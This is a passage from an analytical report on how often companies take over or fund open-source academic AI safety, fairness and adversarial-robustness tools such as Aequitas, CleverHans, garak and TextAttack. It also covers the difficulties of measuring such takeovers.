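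Aequitas, a toolkit for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently, is the hardest to classify. *Aequitas* (2018) introduced it as a project for data scientists and policymakers. The paper's lead author, Pedro Saleiro, later joined Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection to banks. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) described a major extension, and five of its eight authors worked at Feedzai. The others were at the University of Porto and Carnegie Mellon University.

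Feedzai Research's *Code* page lists Aequitas among the company's open-source contributions, but credits the Data Science for Social Good Foundation with starting it. The repository is still under that project's account, dssg, according to Ecosyste.ms. Feedzai has clearly paid for some of the development without taking over the repository, so Aequitas is a fair example of company support, and perhaps of partial corporate adoption.

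CleverHans went in the opposite direction, from company involvement to a university lab. An early version of its documentation names three maintainers, one at OpenAI and two at Pennsylvania State University. A later author list places one of the Penn State maintainers, Nicolas Papernot, at Google Brain, Google's research group, along with Ian Goodfellow, who had been at OpenAI. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now maintains the library. Because Google once employed its leading developers, CleverHans would be included in a count of tools that companies have ever supported, but not in a count of tools that companies control today.

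Hiring a tool's author is too loose a test of a takeover, since the SHAP author's job at Microsoft didn't keep the library maintained. A better test would require evidence that the company paid for work on the tool. That would keep Aequitas in the count and probably remove SHAP.

Measuring how often companies rescue tools also requires a different denominator, which is every tool that was in danger at some point, whether or not it recovered. The 18 inactive tools are a rough starting point, though some may be inactive because they are finished. Judging by their addresses, no company has revived any of them.

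### Why the known cases mislead

People who estimate the rate from memory will probably guess too high. A company that takes over a tool has a reason to announce it, and the company's name then appears on the tool's website and in later articles. Very few people hear about the many tools whose development stopped after their papers came out, such as DEEPSEC, which has five commits by one contributor, all from 2019. Someone who remembers only garak, Promptfoo and LLM Guard could wrongly conclude that companies take over most useful scanners.

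Quiet hires cause the opposite error, because a company can employ a tool's author and let them spend two days a week on it while the repository stays at a university address. garak was in roughly this position in the summer of 2024, so anyone who classified it by its repository address would have called it independent.

These hires are hard to find in public records. Ecosyste.ms lists a repository's former names, which can reveal a move but not a hire, and it lists none for TextAttack. Email addresses help only a little, because many developers commit from personal accounts. Only 23 of CleverHans's 130 contributors used an address that Ecosyste.ms recognised as academic, although the library has had close ties to universities throughout.

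It isn't clear which error is larger. The count of 21 tools avoids the first, because nobody chose the tools for their fame, but it does nothing to reduce the second. To correct the second, a researcher would have to look up where each tool's most active developers worked each year and ask them whether their employer paid for the time they spent on the tool. A good sample would be every safety tool released with a paper at one conference in one year, followed for five years.

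### Companies often write their own tools

Companies can build their own safety tools instead of taking over academic ones, as Microsoft did with PyRIT and Meta did with CyberSecEval. Industry was the largest single source of fairness tools in the list by Mim and colleagues, and a quarter of the robustness tools in the other list began in companies.

A large company has good reasons to build its own tool. Its engineers can design the tool around the company's systems, and it doesn't have to negotiate with a university or persuade a professor to move. It can also reuse academic code without taking responsibility for the original. Counterfit, for example, let Microsoft's testers run attacks from TextAttack, while the University of Virginia continued to maintain that library.

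Tools that begin in companies don't reliably last either. Of the seven industrial tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined, two were active in January 2026, four were inactive, and Microsoft had archived the seventh, PromptBench. The active share was 29%, compared with 14% of the other 21 tools, but with so few tools the gap could easily be chance. Mim and colleagues also found that projects from industry and other non-academic organisations were the most stable, but noted that some academic and individual projects did well too.

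### What makes a takeover likelier

No company took over any of the 21 tools, so the list can't show which traits attract a company. Known takeovers suggest a few such traits, and the 21 tools can be used to check whether any of them is enough on its own to lead to a takeover.

A tool can have many users without a company taking it over. CleverHans had the most stars of the 21 tools in January 2026, followed by TextAttack with 3,300, Foolbox with 2,900 and Torchattacks with 2,100, and no company had taken over any of them. But people linked to NVIDIA began contributing to garak when it was only about seven months old. A large following probably matters more to a company that wants to buy a start-up, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, than to one that wants to hire an expert.

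A clear fit with the company's own products seems to matter more, such as garak's with NeMo Guardrails or Promptfoo's with Frontier. Most of the 21 academic tools attack older kinds of model, such as image classifiers, and it is harder to see which product they would improve.

A worse problem for some tools is that companies may prefer them not to exist. Ojewale and colleagues found that for-profit organisations built 75% of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a company's own data or models, although there were only 12 such tools. They built only 19% of the tools for collecting data about AI systems from outside, such as programs that gather a platform's recommendations. A journalist's tool for investigating a platform needs constant repair because websites keep changing. The platform's owner has little reason to pay for those repairs, and the tool would be useless for its purpose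 if the owner took it over.

A permissive licence makes a takeover simpler but also less necessary, because a company can use the tool without taking it over, as Microsoft did with TextAttack. CleverHans and TextAttack both have the permissive MIT licence, so the licence is at most one of several conditions for a takeover.

A company can't copy the author's knowledge, which may be why so many of these cases involve a hire. But the author has to want the job. A doctoral student about to graduate needs one anyway, while a professor with a permanent post and a laboratory may have little reason to leave. Derczynski kept a professorship while working for NVIDIA. Twelve of the 21 tools are in laboratory accounts, where the repository stays when one person leaves.

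Someone inside the company also has to want the tool. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024) studied the reverse case, in which companies hand AI software to open governance, and found that individual developers often pushed for the donation. Takeovers may well work the same way. If so, they could depend on whether an engineer at the company already uses the tool and has a manager with money to hire, and they would be hard to predict from the tool's stars or licence.
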